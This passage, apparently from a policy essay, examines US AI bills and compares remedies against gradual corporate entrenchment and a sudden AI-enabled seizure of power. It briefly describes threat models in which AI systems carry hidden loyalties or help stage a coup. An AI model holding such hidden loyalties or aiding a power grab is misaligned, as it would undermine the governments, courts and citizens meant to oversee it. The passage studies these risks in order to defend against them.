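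Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, evaluators would start work in the second half of 2028. But the commerce secretary, who works for the president, would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. This power could stop a company from staging a coup. A president could also use it to punish companies that refused to supply loyal AI, so courts would need to be able to review the orders quickly.

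Any testing regime also needs enough testers. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that another proposal would work only as well as the federal testing centre could keep up with new models. The institute suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft, may contain a more useful clause for addressing gradual entrenchment than the three newer bills do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI. This would help settle whether AI is behind the fall in junior hiring, but companies might blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, or deny its role when it was responsible. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years,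 while the newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. That difference matters if the companies have most influence in Washington.

### Which remedies conflict?

| Measure | Against gradual entrenchment | Against a sudden seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys AI from several suppliers | Helps, because no single company can threaten to switch off the state | Helps, because a hidden loyalty in one system reaches fewer places |
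| Legislators and courts have their own advanced AI | Helps them to spot biased forecasts | Helps them to spot a plot |
| People keep key jobs in the army, police and courts | Helps, because the state still needs some citizens | Helps, because people can refuse orders |
| Public fund votes half the shares in AI companies | Helps if many independent bodies vote them | Makes it worse if one person controls the fund |
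| Anyone can download the best models | Helps by lowering prices and profits | Prevents a monopoly but also arms attackers |
| One secure national AI project | Makes it worse | Protects against theft but gives its leaders exclusive access |

Keeping people in the army and the courts may be the most valuable of these, because people can refuse orders, and both dangers would remove that ability. But a human judge costs more than software, and a country that keeps human soldiers may lose to one that doesn't. A government could reduce these problems by keeping people only where refusal matters most, such as among those who can order force against citizens. They would still need to understand the orders well enough to know when to refuse.

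The hardest conflict is between wide access and security. Drago and Laine would spread AI as widely as possible and rely on better defences to limit the damage. Forethought worries more about dangerous abilities spreading, and would share those with only a limited number of officials, auditors and company staff. A few hundred people might well be enough to expose a coup, but they wouldn't stop gradual entrenchment, because the companies and their allies would still understand markets and politics far better than voters did.

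One compromise would be to give the monitored group each new model first and everyone else six months later, once defenders had fixed the weaknesses it found. The insiders' advantage would depend on takeoff speed, as a company's lead over its rivals does. Their models would be about 40% better than the public's if AI's ability doubled every year, but 64 times better if it doubled every month, which would make a six-month delay far too long.
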